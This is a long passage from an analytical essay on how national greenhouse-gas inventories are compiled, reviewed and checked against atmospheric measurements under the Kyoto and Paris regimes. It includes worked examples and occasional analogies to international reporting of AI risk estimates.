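Reviewers judge an inventory by five principles defined in the guidelines that governments adopted for Annex I countries: transparency, accuracy, completeness, consistency and comparability. Transparency requires compilers to explain their data, assumptions and methods clearly enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation. A complete inventory covers the whole territory and every source, sink and gas for which the IPCC provides a method, so the gap for poultry breaks no rule. Consistency requires the same methods and compatible data for every year. Comparability requires countries to use the agreed methods and tables.

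The guidelines test accuracy much as the IPCC tests good practice, requiring estimates to be free of bias "as far as can be judged". Governments added that qualification because nobody can observe a country's true total. If China had used the IPCC's default values for its coal in good faith, its estimate would have met the definition until somebody sampled the mines, and would have failed it afterwards, although the emissions were the same throughout. Accuracy is the only principle that concerns whether the numbers are true. Reviewers can check the other four largely from the submitted documents, and most of the detailed rules serve those four.

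### Gaps

A blank cell would leave a reader unsure whether the country had no such source, had not looked for one, or had counted it in another row, so the government must enter a code instead. NO ("not occurring") is a factual claim that the activity does not take place in the country, and evidence of the activity would disprove it. A government that enters NE ("not estimated") admits that the activity may well exist but nobody has estimated its emissions. IE ("included elsewhere") means the emissions are counted in another part of the inventory. A government that uses NE or IE must list each case in a separate table on completeness, with the reason for the omission or the place where the emissions now appear. NA ("not applicable") marks an activity that takes place but gives off none of the gas in question.

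The rules agreed in Katowice limit the use of NE ("not estimated"), because a government could otherwise write it wherever an estimate would be embarrassing. A country may leave out a source as insignificant only if its likely emissions are below 0.05 percent of the national total, excluding the land sector, or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. Together, the sources left out for this reason must stay below 0.1 percent of the same total.

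If the country in the table emits 100 million tonnes in all, it may omit single sources below 50,000 tonnes, as long as the omissions total no more than 100,000 tonnes. It could therefore omit its goats (2,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent) and horses (15,100), but not its pigs (84,000). To show that a source is small enough to omit, the compiler has to multiply a rough number of animals by the default factor, which is more or less the same work as making the estimate. Under the Annex I guidelines, a country that had once reported a source had to keep reporting it.

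States could borrow these codes for AI more easily than emission factors, because the codes don't depend on past measurements. At present, a government that has tested whether an AI system can help someone build a biological weapon, and found that it can't, may publish no more than a government that has never tested. A form like this one would require the first to report a negative result and the second to write "not estimated".

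### Secrets

Some emissions figures would reveal how much a company produces. Suppose a country has a single factory that makes nitric acid, a raw material for fertiliser, and that it releases 700 tonnes of nitrous oxide a year. The IPCC default for a common type of plant is 7 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. A competitor could divide the first figure by the second and work out that the factory makes about 100,000 tonnes of acid a year.

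The compiler may therefore write C, for "confidential", in the cells for nitric acid and include the emissions in the figure for a larger group of chemicals. The national total still contains those 700 tonnes. Hiding one cell is often not enough, because a reader who knows the group's total and every other figure in it can find the hidden one by subtraction. The compiler then has to hide a second figure or merge several rows. Readers can no longer check the factor, but reviewers can see the figures if they agree to keep them secret.

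Marking confidential entries "C" works because confidential sources make up a small part of most inventories. An AI risk estimate would depend much more on information that companies and armed forces keep secret, and a table with most cells marked "C" would be of little use to other states.

### Revisions

Compilers keep improving their methods, and an improvement can look like a cut in emissions. The manure of 350,000 dairy cows gave 5,530 tonnes of methane by the Tier 1 method and 4,850 by the invented Tier 2 method. If the country had 400,000 such cows in 1990, kept and fed in the same way, Tier 1 would give 6,320 tonnes for that year. If the compiler then moved to Tier 2 only for the latest year, the table would show a 23 percent fall. The herd shrank by only 12.5 percent, and the change of method accounts for the rest.

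The compiler must therefore recalculate the whole series with the new method. The 1990 figure becomes 5,540 tonnes, and the fall is 12.5 percent. Imperfect figures were good enough for the Kyoto bargain because their errors stayed constant, which they would not have done without this rule. The country also has to report the old and new figures, the reason for the change and its effect on the trend, so anyone can check whether a government's revisions always make its record look better.

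The new method often needs data that nobody collected in 1990. One of the IPCC's remedies is to run both methods for the years when both are possible and scale the older figures by the ratio of the results. Here the ratio is 4,850 to 5,530, or 0.88, so the compiler would multiply every older Tier 1 figure by 0.88. This assumes the ratio never changed. Teng and Zhu object to using a single carbon factor for all years of Chinese coal, and their objection applies here too, since a country's farms, like its mines, may have been quite different thirty years earlier.

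Recalculating past emissions complicates targets because it can change the baseline. Under the Kyoto Protocol, reviewers checked each country's base-year emissions once, and its allowance for 2008 to 2012 then stayed fixed, whatever the compilers learned later. This made the allowance predictable, but a country could be comparing emissions measured with a new method to an allowance based on an old one.

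The rule would be even more useful for AI than for methane. If a government puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 percent in one report and at 0.5 percent in the next, readers can't tell whether the world became safer or the estimators changed their method. If the government also published the new method's estimate for the earlier year, readers could tell.

### Two tracks

For most of the Convention's history, only the Annex I countries had to follow rules this strict. They sent tables and a methods document every year, and teams of foreign experts reviewed them. The other countries reported their emissions in national communications, which are general reports on climate policy. UNFCCC's *National Communication submissions from Non-Annex I Parties* describes these as due within three years of joining the Convention and every four years after that. Many governments were very late. Somalia,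 South Sudan and Equatorial Guinea sent their first only in 2019, and Qatar, one of the world's richest countries per head, sent its second in October 2025.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, compared the two groups in *Climate Change* (2010). It chose seven of the largest emitters from each group and interviewed 15 experts. The auditors judged that the seven Annex I countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, Russia, Japan and Australia) had sent good inventories in 2009, which readers could for the most part compare with one another. Most of those from Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and South Korea were out of date, less comparable and of lower quality. The experts blamed missing data, scientific uncertainty, weak incentives and the looser guidelines.

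GAO did not check the Annex I inventories itself but relied on the findings of the Convention's own reviewers, so the good marks come partly from within the system being judged. For the other seven countries, where no reviews existed, the auditors looked at things like whether an inventory covered all the main gases and sectors and more than one year. These checks showed how much the governments had left out, but little about whether the numbers they did report were right.

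The division between Annex I and other countries also no longer matched their emissions. By GAO's figures, Annex I countries emitted 13.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy in 1992, against 7.6 billion for all other countries. In 2008 the others overtook them, by 15.5 billion to 14.9 billion, so more than half of energy-related carbon dioxide, the world's largest source of emissions, now came from countries whose reports were not reviewed. Experts told GAO that this arrangement might not be good enough to monitor a future agreement, though some thought the dispute over who should cut emissions was the harder problem.

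### One set of tables

Governments began to close the gap when they asked developing countries for shorter update reports every two years from 2014, and they merged the tracks with the rules agreed in Katowice in 2018. Every party to the Paris Agreement now submits a biennial transparency report, which contains its inventory and an account of progress on its pledge. Annex I countries still send an inventory every year as well. A developing country that lacks the capacity to meet certain rules may follow an easier version, which has its own lower limit:

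| Rule | Ordinary version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others in its pledge or earlier reports |
| Years | Every year from 1990 | The reference year of its pledge, and every year from 2020 |
| Age of the latest data | At most two years | At most three years |
| One source left out as insignificant | Below 0.05 percent or 500,000 tonnes | Below 0.1 percent or 1 million tonnes |
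| All such sources together | Below 0.1 percent | Below 0.2 percent |

A developing country that uses an easier reporting rule marks the affected cells FX, for "flexibility", explains what capacity it lacks, and estimates when it will be able to meet the full rule. The government decides whether it needs the easier rule, and reviewers may not question that decision. Even Qatar, which is rich but counts as a developing country, could in principle use it. This latitude was presumably needed to get every country to use the same tables, and it seems reasonable because the concessions are small and anyone can see who is using them. Under the old system, readers had to work out what was missing for each country.

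Developing countries have found the new tables difficult. In June 2026 the UNFCCC secretariat summarised their experience in *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). More than twenty countries reported a learning curve, including difficulty filling in the tables and working in English. More than twenty depended heavily on foreign consultants. One group complained that the reporting tools suited large emitters better than small islands. Two governments wanted clearer guidance on flexibility, and one of them asked for a manual so that all review teams would treat it the same way.

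### Who reports

The first transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. Two months later, 105 parties had submitted theirs and 90, all outside Annex I, had not (Pingault and Martius, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, 2025). By 31 October 2026, according to the Emirates news agency, WAM (2026), 137 parties had reported, and their reports covered some 85 percent of the world's emissions. That share was up from about 75 percent in April 2025 (UNFCCC, *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports*, 2025). India probably accounts for much of the increase, since it is the third-largest emitter and its first report dates from 2026 (Climate Change Laws of the World, *India Biennial Transparency Report. BTR1*, 2026).

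The latest count is 140 first reports, of which expert teams had reviewed 112. It comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, that November. Governments never adopted the draft because they disagreed over whether to mention the move away from fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The duty to report still applies because it does not depend on such texts.

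About 55 countries, all of them developing, have still not reported. Not all are breaking the rules, because the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Of those, 27 had reported by June 2026. The committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement can prompt and advise governments but can't punish them. In July 2026 the committee found 105 parties in compliance with the mandatory reporting requirements, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). C2ES, a US climate policy institute, put the committee's pending cases at roughly 59 in August, including cases about late pledges as well as late reports.

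Second biennial transparency reports are due on 31 December 2026. Many Annex I countries have already submitted the inventory part, because their yearly inventory deadline falls in April. On 20 May 2026, UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* listed inventories from 38 parties, all but one of them in Annex I. Russia's entry was still empty.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement for a second time (Geo News, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, 2026), so it no longer has to submit a transparency report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to leave the Convention as well. A withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice at the earliest, so at the end of 2026 the United States is still a party and must still submit a yearly inventory.

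The United States had already missed the April 2025 deadline for its inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency had compiled the inventory, but the government did not submit it. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it that May. It is less clear whether the United States submitted one in 2026. The country is not on the secretariat's list for that year, but the list covers only parties to the Paris Agreement.

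## How expert review teams check a report

After a government submits its tables and methods document, specialists from other countries look for gaps, mistakes and figures they can't trace. Governments adopted the first rules for these reviews in 1999 and revised them in 2002 (UNFCCC, 2013) and again in 2014. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that didn't correct a serious fault could lose money and trading rights. Under the Paris Agreement, a similar team can only make recommendations, and other governments may then question the country in public.

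### From the April deadline to the published report

If the invented country whose landfills emit 8 million of its 100 million tonnes belongs to Annex I, it must submit its inventory by 15 April. UNFCCC (2002), a draft of the revised rules, describes the next steps in the most detail, and the later procedure follows it closely.

Secretariat staff first check the report's form more than its content. They check whether the tables are complete, whether a code explains every gap, whether the series runs unbroken from the base year, and whether the national total excludes fuel for international transport. They also look for a second, simpler calculation of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, based on the country's total fuel supply. In the draft, the secretariat had three weeks to write up its findings and the country had three weeks to comment.

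Next, in a standardised comparison, the staff set each implied emission factor beside those of other countries and the country's own earlier figures, and compare its activity data with outside statistics where they can. They also work out their own list of key categories. Suppose the invented country's figures for cars, cows and power stations look ordinary, but it reports a third less landfilled waste per inhabitant than its neighbours. This could be a mistake, or its people may recycle more. The staff note the difference in an assessment that goes to the country and the review team but not to the public.

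The review itself usually takes a week. In a desk review, the experts work from home. In a centralised review, they meet in one place and go through several countries' inventories, and in an in-country review, they visit the compilers. The draft planned a visit to every Annex I country once in five years. Visiting reviewers follow the paper trail from the original data to the reported figure, and look at who does what and how the office keeps its records.

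The team and the country do most of this work by exchanging questions and answers, now through a shared website. A reviewer asks the invented country why its waste figure is low. The compiler replies that the figure covers only household rubbish, and that nobody has collected data on what factories bury on their own land. The team then advises the country on how to estimate the missing emissions.

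The team then sends the country a draft report. Under the 2002 draft rules, the country had four weeks to comment. The two sides try to agree on the text, and if they can't, the country may add its own explanation in a separate section. The secretariat publishes the final report.

Reviews take longer than the drafters hoped. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2023) gives the dates for each country. A team was in Tokyo from 29 August to 3 September 2022, and its report on Japan came out on 28 February 2023, six months after the visit began. The 2002 draft had allowed 14 weeks. By mid-May 2023 the secretariat had published every report from that round except the one on the United States.

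### Who sits on a team

The 2002 draft gave a visiting team six members, one for each of the five sectors and a generalist for matters that span sectors, such as uncertainty and key categories. Teams that review several countries are larger. In 2023 the secretariat invited two to four experts for each sector and two generalists. Two members also serve as lead reviewers, who coordinate the questions and make sure the team treats countries alike. An officer from the secretariat organises the review and helps edit the report.

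Governments nominate the experts to a roster, and intergovernmental organisations nominate a few more. The secretariat trains and tests them, then picks the teams under the rules in UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*. Experts may not review their own country, or one that nominated them or pays for them. Each team has two lead reviewers, one from an Annex I country and one from a country outside Annex I. The same team may not review a country twice in a row. Reviewers serve in a personal capacity, must refrain from political judgements, and must keep a country's confidential data secret even after they leave the team.

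Of the 127 people who reviewed inventories in 2023, 57 came from countries outside Annex I, a more balanced mix than one might expect. Zimbabwe filled five places, as many as the United Kingdom. Two reviewers came from China and one from India, although no team had ever reviewed those countries' own inventories under the Annex I rules. A government criticized by a team drawn from this group can't easily dismiss the criticism as the view of a rival bloc.

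Finding enough reviewers is difficult. In September 2023 the roster held 2,535 inventory experts, of whom 529 had passed the compulsory examinations. That year the secretariat invited 181 people, and 51 declined because of other work, lack of funds or similar reasons. Forty-three took the taught basic course, 20 sat the examinations and 13 qualified. Nobody took the course on reviewing complex models, though Tier 3 estimates often depend on such models. Few people know enough about testing advanced AI systems to check another country's tests, and many of them work for the companies that build the systems. A review of AI risk estimates would therefore need rules about reviewers' employers as well as their nationality.

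The reviews are also short of money. All 43 Annex I parties submitted inventories in both 2022 and 2023. The secretariat organised individual reviews of 38 of them in 2022, the last review cycle of the Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period, and of ten in 2023.

### Adjustments

Under Kyoto, each country with a target received one emission unit for every tonne it was allowed to emit between 2008 and 2012. It could buy more units or sell spare ones, and at the end it had to hand over a unit for every tonne in its inventory. A government that left a million tonnes out of its inventory could keep or sell a million units it should have handed over.

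Reviewers could therefore correct the omission themselves if the country did not. UNFCCC's *Guidelines for review under Article 8 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2012), a proposed update of the Kyoto rules, keeps the original sequence. The team puts its questions to the country, advises it on a correction and gives it time to make one. The list of unresolved problems was known as the "Saturday paper" because reviewers used to hand it over on the last day of the review week. If the country had not supplied an acceptable estimate by the deadline, the team calculated one itself, called an adjustment.

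Suppose the invented country still has no data on factory waste. The reviewers take the amount of waste per unit of industrial output from similar countries, apply the IPCC's default emission factors, and arrive at 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. They multiply this by a safety factor, say 1.2, and add 1.2 million tonnes to the country's total. The 1.2 is invented, but the real method used larger factors for more uncertain sources. For the base year, the factor was below one, because a higher emissions estimate would have given the country a larger allowance.

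Governments had deliberately set the adjustment to the country's disadvantage. If a unit cost 10 euros, the extra 200,000 tonnes would cost the invented country 2 million euros a year, probably more than a survey of factory waste. Without the safety factor, a government that suspected its true emissions were above the reviewers' best guess would have done better to stay silent. Governments also worried that some teams might be harsher than others. According to the UNFCCC, when they adopted the technical guidance, they asked the lead reviewers to recommend ways of applying it more consistently.

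Reviewers could make an adjustment without knowing the true figure because the IPCC's defaults gave them an agreed method of producing a substitute. AI risk has no such defaults, but states could agree on a cruder substitute, such as counting an AI system as able to help build a biological weapon until its government reports a test showing otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the government, as the Kyoto rule did, though it would give reviewers a yes or no instead of a probability.

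### The compliance committee and Greece

If a problem broke a mandatory rule, affected the country's commitments and remained unresolved after the country had had chances to fix it, the reviewers listed it in their report as a "question of implementation". It then went to the Protocol's compliance committee. The reviewers established the facts and left any penalty to others, which made it easier for them to stay out of politics.

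The committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch of ten members, which could impose consequences. If a country broke the reporting rules, the enforcement branch could declare it non-compliant, demand a plan to correct the problem, and suspend its right to trade emission units. A country that exceeded its allowance would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess.

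Greece was the first country to come before the enforcement branch. A review team visited Athens in April 2007, when the environment ministry was moving the technical work on the inventory from one outside institution to another. The team was not satisfied that Greece had the staff and arrangements to keep producing an inventory on time. In its report at the end of December, it raised a question of implementation about Greece's national system, the offices, people and procedures that produce the inventory. It did not accuse Greece of falsifying its emissions.

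The branch heard Greece's case in March 2008. On 17 April it declared the country non-compliant, suspended it from Kyoto's trading mechanisms and gave it three months to submit a plan. Greece reorganised its inventory work, and another review team visited in September. On 13 November the branch found that there was no longer a question about Greece's compliance and restored its access to the mechanisms.

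The branch later suspended Croatia in 2009, Bulgaria in 2010, and Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania in 2011. Croatia's case concerned the calculation of its allowance, and the others concerned their national systems or inventories. All five regained their rights, though Croatia waited more than two years. The branch dropped Canada's case in 2008. Reviewers had found that Canada's registry for tracking emission units wasn't working, but it was working by the time the branch met.

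Suspension hurt countries that wanted to trade. Emissions in Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had collapsed along with their heavy industry after 1990, which left them with many spare units that they couldn't sell while suspended. Buyers were in effect paying for confidence that a seller's tonnes were real, so every honest seller had an interest in the checks.

### Review under the Paris Agreement

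The Paris rules require reviewers to work in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". The team checks whether the report follows the agreed rules and considers the country's progress towards its own pledge. It recommends changes where the country has broken a mandatory rule and encourages them where the rule is optional. It may not replace a number in the report, refer the country for a penalty, or judge whether the country's pledge or policies are adequate. A developing country can decline a visit and have its report reviewed remotely.

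If the invented country submitted the same inventory under the Paris Agreement, the reviewers would find the same gap and recommend that it estimate emissions from factory waste. The next team would check whether it had, but in the meantime the total would stay at 100 million tonnes.

Six experts from Türkiye, India and Australia spent five days reviewing the Philippines' first transparency report, according to a government press release in the newspaper SunStar. They held question sessions with the ministries for energy, transport, agriculture and the environment, among others. Robert Borje, who runs the Philippine climate commission, said the review showed what more his country needed to do and what it could adopt from others. A government press release is unlikely to mention disagreements, but the visit plausibly brought together officials who supply data for the same report and seldom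 meet.

A public stage, officially called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress, follows the technical review. Any government may send the country written questions, and the country answers in writing. Its delegates then present their report at a United Nations climate meeting and take more questions from other delegations. The first sessions took place in 2025, according to C2ES's *Tracking Progress Under the Paris Agreement*.

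Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, who had long experience of inventories and their review, warned in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (2019) that simply scaling up the old procedure to cover so many countries would not be sustainable. They estimated that, if every country reported on time, the first round would need about three times as many experts as the reviews of 2017 and 2018, and the secretariat would need some 98 review officers instead of about 25. They proposed paying reviewers, at roughly 4 million dollars a year, and letting organisations outside government nominate them.

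The system kept working, partly because many countries reported late or not at all. In mid-November 2026, six weeks before the second round was due, 28 of the 140 first reports still had no finished review. According to the UNFCCC draft for the Antalya conference, 80 countries had entered the public stage.

The public stage has been the weaker part. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 assessment of the first round by the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, was favourable on the whole and found the expert reviews constructive. But it also found that governments and civil society had given the public stage far less attention than its designers envisaged. I give this finding more weight because it comes from sympathisers. Trigg Talley and Katia Simeonova, who co-wrote the assessment, worked on climate reporting for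 years, he at the US State Department and she at the Convention's secretariat.

### Strict review of a few, mild review of most

Kyoto's procedure was better than the Paris one at correcting a doubtful number. It gave the government a deadline, a reason to meet it, and a substitute figure if it did not. Greece had to repair its national system within months. A Paris review would have recommended the same repair but could not have required it.

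But it covered only the countries that had accepted binding targets, which numbered fewer than forty and did not include the United States, China or India. The strictest penalty was also the easiest to escape, because a country over its allowance would lose tonnes from its next allowance but could ask for a bigger one in negotiations or refuse to take part. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the Protocol. Its environment minister said that meeting the target would have meant sending about 14 billion Canadian dollars abroad. The withdrawal took effect before the end of 2012, so the committee never ruled on Canada's excess.

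The Paris review covers most of the world, including countries whose inventories no foreign team had reviewed so fully before. I think governments would not have accepted Kyoto's penalties on that scale. Many developing countries had resisted international checks on their climate policies for years, and the common system they agreed to has gentler wording and allowances for countries with less capacity. The wording is also weaker than the earlier rules for rich countries, whose reviews had to be "thorough and comprehensive" and did not have to be non-intrusive.

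Each treaty's review rules suited its targets. Kyoto's reviewers could change a country's total because the treaty set binding targets to check it against. Under Paris, governments choose their own targets, which aren't binding, and a review team that replaced a figure could affect whether a country met its target. States that wanted a strict review of AI risk estimates would need something to withhold from governments that ignored the reviewers, just as countries could lose the right to trade emissions under Kyoto. Access to advanced computer chips might work, but only for countries that don't make their own.

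### Does openness change what governments do?

Officials often call transparency the backbone of the Paris Agreement. On this view, voluntary pledges can still lead to deep emissions cuts, because regular reports show which countries are falling behind, and other governments, voters and campaigners then press those countries to do more. This works only if someone reads the reports, can tell from them that a country is doing too little, and has some influence over that country.

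Some scholars of climate governance doubt that this will happen. Governments pick their own base years, end dates, sectors and gases, so even complete disclosure doesn't make their efforts comparable. If one country promises to cut emissions by 30 percent from 2005 and another promises to cut emissions per unit of output, a reader can check whether each kept its promise but can't tell which promised more, and reviewers aren't allowed to make that comparison. The critics also say the new rules add much more work for developing countries than for rich ones, which were already reporting in detail. They conclude that transparency is most useful when targets are binding and specific, and can't make up for the lack of such targets.

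The low attendance at the public stage supports the critics, since outside pressure needs an audience. The earlier record also supports them to some extent. The IPCC had indicated that developed countries should cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2020. According to the UNFCCC draft, they did not, although their inventories had gone through the strictest reviews in the system. This range was never a binding target, though, and the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol did meet their obligations for 2008 to 2012, some by buying units. This record is roughly what the critics would predict.

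The reply is that most of the benefit comes from inside the country. UN Climate Change's *Enhanced international collaboration accelerates global transparency efforts* (2026) describes reports as evidence that governments use to set priorities and improve their policies, and argues that showing progress builds trust between countries. C2ES's *Capitalizing On Transparency to Accelerate Climate Action* treats the lack of penalties as an advantage because it allows productive conversations. A ministry has less reason to hide its problems from reviewers if it expects advice rather than a fine. The Philippine officials described their review in much the same way.

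I find this reply convincing about the quality of reporting but only plausible about emissions. Hanle and colleagues saw clear improvements in countries' reports as a direct result of review. But the main evidence for a wider effect comes from organisations that run or promote the system. According to the UNFCCC draft, countries have lowered expected warming from more than 4°C, on some projections made before the Paris Agreement, to about 2.6°C if they carry out their plans in full. Cheaper solar panels, domestic politics and the pledges themselves could all have contributed, and nobody has separated out the effect of review. Governments that report willingly may also be the ones that would have acted anyway. A better test would be to follow countries after their first full review under Paris and check whether they changed any policy as a result. By the time the second reports arrive, most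 of the reviewed countries will have received published recommendations that the reports can be compared with.

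## Whether the reviewed numbers are right

A country can use an approved method, fill in every table, recalculate its old figures properly and still report the wrong total. Review teams check the method, tables and recalculations from documents. They don't take air samples, and no rule obliges anyone else to compare an inventory with the atmosphere. In *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, Pulles (2016) distinguishes the reviewers' work, which is validation against agreed requirements, from verification against independent measurements. Pulles had served as a lead reviewer and wanted to know how much validation had changed the numbers.

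### What the reviews cost and what they changed

To estimate how much work the reviews take, Pulles sent a questionnaire in early 2016 to about 200 people who had worked as reviewers or for the secretariat, and 46 replied. By their estimates, reviewing a single country by visiting it takes about 150 working days across everyone involved, including preparation, the week-long visit and writing the report. When a team reviews several countries in one place, each country takes 83. About 40 countries were reviewed each year, about a fifth of them by visit, so the total came to about 4,000 working days a year, a quarter of them worked by secretariat staff. That is roughly 18 people employed full time, which seems a small staff for a system that underpinned a market in emission units. The figure is only a rough guide, because it rests on the recollections of the minority who answered.

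Compilers must recalculate past years, so each country's submissions from 2010 to 2014 contain five estimates for 2008, with a round of review between each one and the next. Pulles compared these estimates to measure the effect of review. If reviews were making the totals more accurate, the later estimates should differ from the earlier ones by more than the margin of error, or at least drift in one direction as compilers filled gaps.

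Outside the land sector, most changes in a sector's figure from one submission to the next were between 0.03 and 3 percent, and decreases were as common as increases. National totals changed less, because changes in different sectors partly cancelled out. Countries generally estimated the uncertainty of those totals at 3 to 8 percent. Pulles attributed most of the changes to review, although some came from new statistics. But he could not show that the later estimates were closer to the truth.

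In the land sector, by contrast, Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland reported a net source of emissions for 2008 in some submissions and a net sink in others. Because successive review teams had accepted these reversals, Pulles blamed the IPCC's guidance, which he thought was either incomplete or open to conflicting readings. He suggested dropping the sector from reporting if the real cause was scientific uncertainty.

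For the other sectors, he proposed that reviewers ignore any fault that changed the national total, or the total of a main sector, by less than half or a third of its uncertainty range. This would apply only if the country's national system had passed a review and had not changed since. He had in mind the Paris Agreement, under which about four times as many countries would report half as often, doubling the review work.

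The invented country from earlier sections emits 100 million tonnes, plus or minus 6.1 million, and its waste sector emits 8 million, plus or minus 4 million. The missing emissions from factory waste are 1 million tonnes, less than a third of either range, so the team would not object. Under Kyoto, at 10 euros a unit, the omission would have been worth 10 million euros a year. Pulles accepts that science can't settle such a case when a country's emissions are very close to its target, because the country has either met the target or missed it. He says no such case arose in the first Kyoto period.

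His rule has two other weaknesses. It tests faults one at a time, but omissions all lower the total, so a dozen immaterial ones could together be material. It also allows bigger faults in countries with worse data, because their ranges are wider.

Pulles still thought review gave governments confidence that the figures were good enough to use, deterred cheating and improved documentation, as the growing length of the methods documents suggested. His comparison could not have detected deterrence, because a government that expects foreign specialists to ask for its calculations may never report a false figure. It also leaves out the early years of review, when the teams probably had the most to correct.

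Stability also does not prove that the figures are right. The same office made all five estimates, largely from the same statistics and emission factors, so they share many of the same errors.

### Reading emissions from the air

Scientists can estimate a country's emissions without using its statistics. Instruments on hilltops and tall masts record the concentration of a gas, often every hour or so, and scientists use a weather model to trace where the air came from. For *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues simulated the release of 20,000 particles from each station every hour and followed them backwards through the recorded weather for up to 30 days. Researchers use these paths to calculate how much a tonne of gas emitted in each place would raise the reading at the station. Then, in a process called inverse modelling, they start with a first guess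 of emissions, calculate the readings it would produce, and adjust the guess until the calculated readings fit the measured ones.

Take an invented country with a single station. The first guess is 100,000 tonnes of methane a year, with a standard deviation of 20,000. According to the weather model, every 1,000 tonnes raises the reading by 0.5 units. The station records 65 units above the background, with a standard deviation of 5, whereas the first guess would produce only 50. With x for emissions in thousands of tonnes, the modeller looks for the value that makes this sum smallest:

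J(x) = (x − 100)² ÷ (2 × 20²) + (65 − 0.5x)² ÷ (2 × 5²)

The first term grows as x moves away from the first guess, and the second grows as the calculated reading moves away from the measured one. The sum is smallest at x = 124, with a standard deviation of about 9. The measurement alone would give 130, so the first guess lowers the estimate. A modeller who wants an independent check therefore gives the first guess a wide margin of error or takes it from a source other than the country's inventory. Real calculations use the same method with many map squares instead of one country and thousands of readings instead of one.

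Henne, Brito Melo and colleagues (2026) compare inventories with emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements in *From Atmospheric Observations to Validation of Greenhouse Gas Emission Inventories*, a presentation from the Swiss research laboratory Empa. They write that "The atmosphere cannot be deceived!", but their results suggest that the weather models behind the estimates can still be wrong. Empa's estimate of Swiss methane emissions is considerably higher than the inventory's, but it changes with how finely the model divides up the landscape. A coarser set of European models comes much closer to the inventory, though it cannot represent the Alps properly. For nitrous oxide, Empa's estimates agree with the inventory.

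The United Kingdom was the first country to make such a comparison, in 2003, according to the Met Office's *UK Greenhouse Gas Emission Verification System*. Henne and colleagues list a dozen countries that now include one in the methods document they send to the Convention: the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, Spain, Australia, South Korea, Canada, Indonesia, New Zealand and, in brackets, the United States. The list is open-ended, but Indonesia is the only country on it that isn't rich. *National greenhouse gas budgets reconciliation 2025* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2026) compares inventories with inverse models from research teams around the world, which is a way to examine countries that make no comparison of their own.

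### Dutch methane

The methane annex of the Dutch methods document for 2026 uses results from PARIS, an EU-funded project that draws on about 40 measuring stations across Europe, and a separate calculation with a German system. Henne and colleagues report that the models put Dutch methane emissions 40 to 66 percent above the inventory, which exceeds the usual 30 percent uncertainty for methane.

Nobody has established why the measurements show more methane than the inventory. Henne and colleagues mention natural gas, organic soils and inland waters as possible causes. If pipelines leak more than compilers assume, the inventory is wrong. But if the extra methane comes from ditches and lakes, part of it may be natural or fall outside the inventory's definitions, so the inventory and the measurements could both be right.

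Methane is also difficult for inventory compilers, because much of it leaks by accident between the gas well and the consumer. The National Academies' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Information for Decision Making* (2022) reports that few or no representative statistics exist for such leaks. Chemical measurements can help distinguish the sources. Methane in natural gas often comes with ethane, unlike methane from cattle, and the two also differ in their proportions of heavy and light carbon atoms. Researchers have too few of these measurements to divide a national total among its sources, so the Dutch compilers know the size of the disagreement but not which row of the table to change.

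### A hotspot near Heilbronn

Sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) is an insulating gas used in electrical switchgear. One kilogram warms the climate about as much as 24 tonnes of carbon dioxide. German manufacturers once also put it in soundproof windows, and the compilers of Germany's inventory assume that it escapes when builders throw the windows away after 25 years. Disposal of these windows accounts for 82 percent of the SF6 emissions in the inventory for 2020 and 68 percent for 2022.

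Goethe University Frankfurt's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2* reports that the highest SF6 readings in the European part of one international network came from a hilltop observatory near Frankfurt when the wind blew from the south. If the windows were the main source, emissions should have been spread across the country, with somewhat more around big cities. The German Environment Agency funded a closer study, in which Meixner and colleagues combined readings from 22 stations from 2020 to 2023. They traced 37 percent of Germany's emissions to the region around Heilbronn in the southwest, which has the only plant in Europe known to produce and recycle SF6.

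The inventory's national total for 2020 looked plausible, at 132 tonnes against a measured 112, plus or minus 26, but it attributed about 108 of those tonnes to windows. The measurements placed 59 tonnes in the southwestern region, leaving 53 for the rest of the country, so the inventory's figure for windows was probably far too high and its figure for industry far too low. A second team's model, which did not use the two stations that detect the gas most often, found the same hotspot but attributed only 28 of 119 tonnes to it. On that estimate, the windows figure could be much closer to correct.

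Both sets of results are hard to reconcile with the plant's report. Its owner, the chemicals company Solvay, reported emissions of 56 kilograms for 2023, according to GEA's *Umweltministerin verteidigt Vorgehen zu Treibhausgas-Leck* (2026), a German newspaper report. The researchers' average for the region was about 30 tonnes a year, more than 500 times as much.

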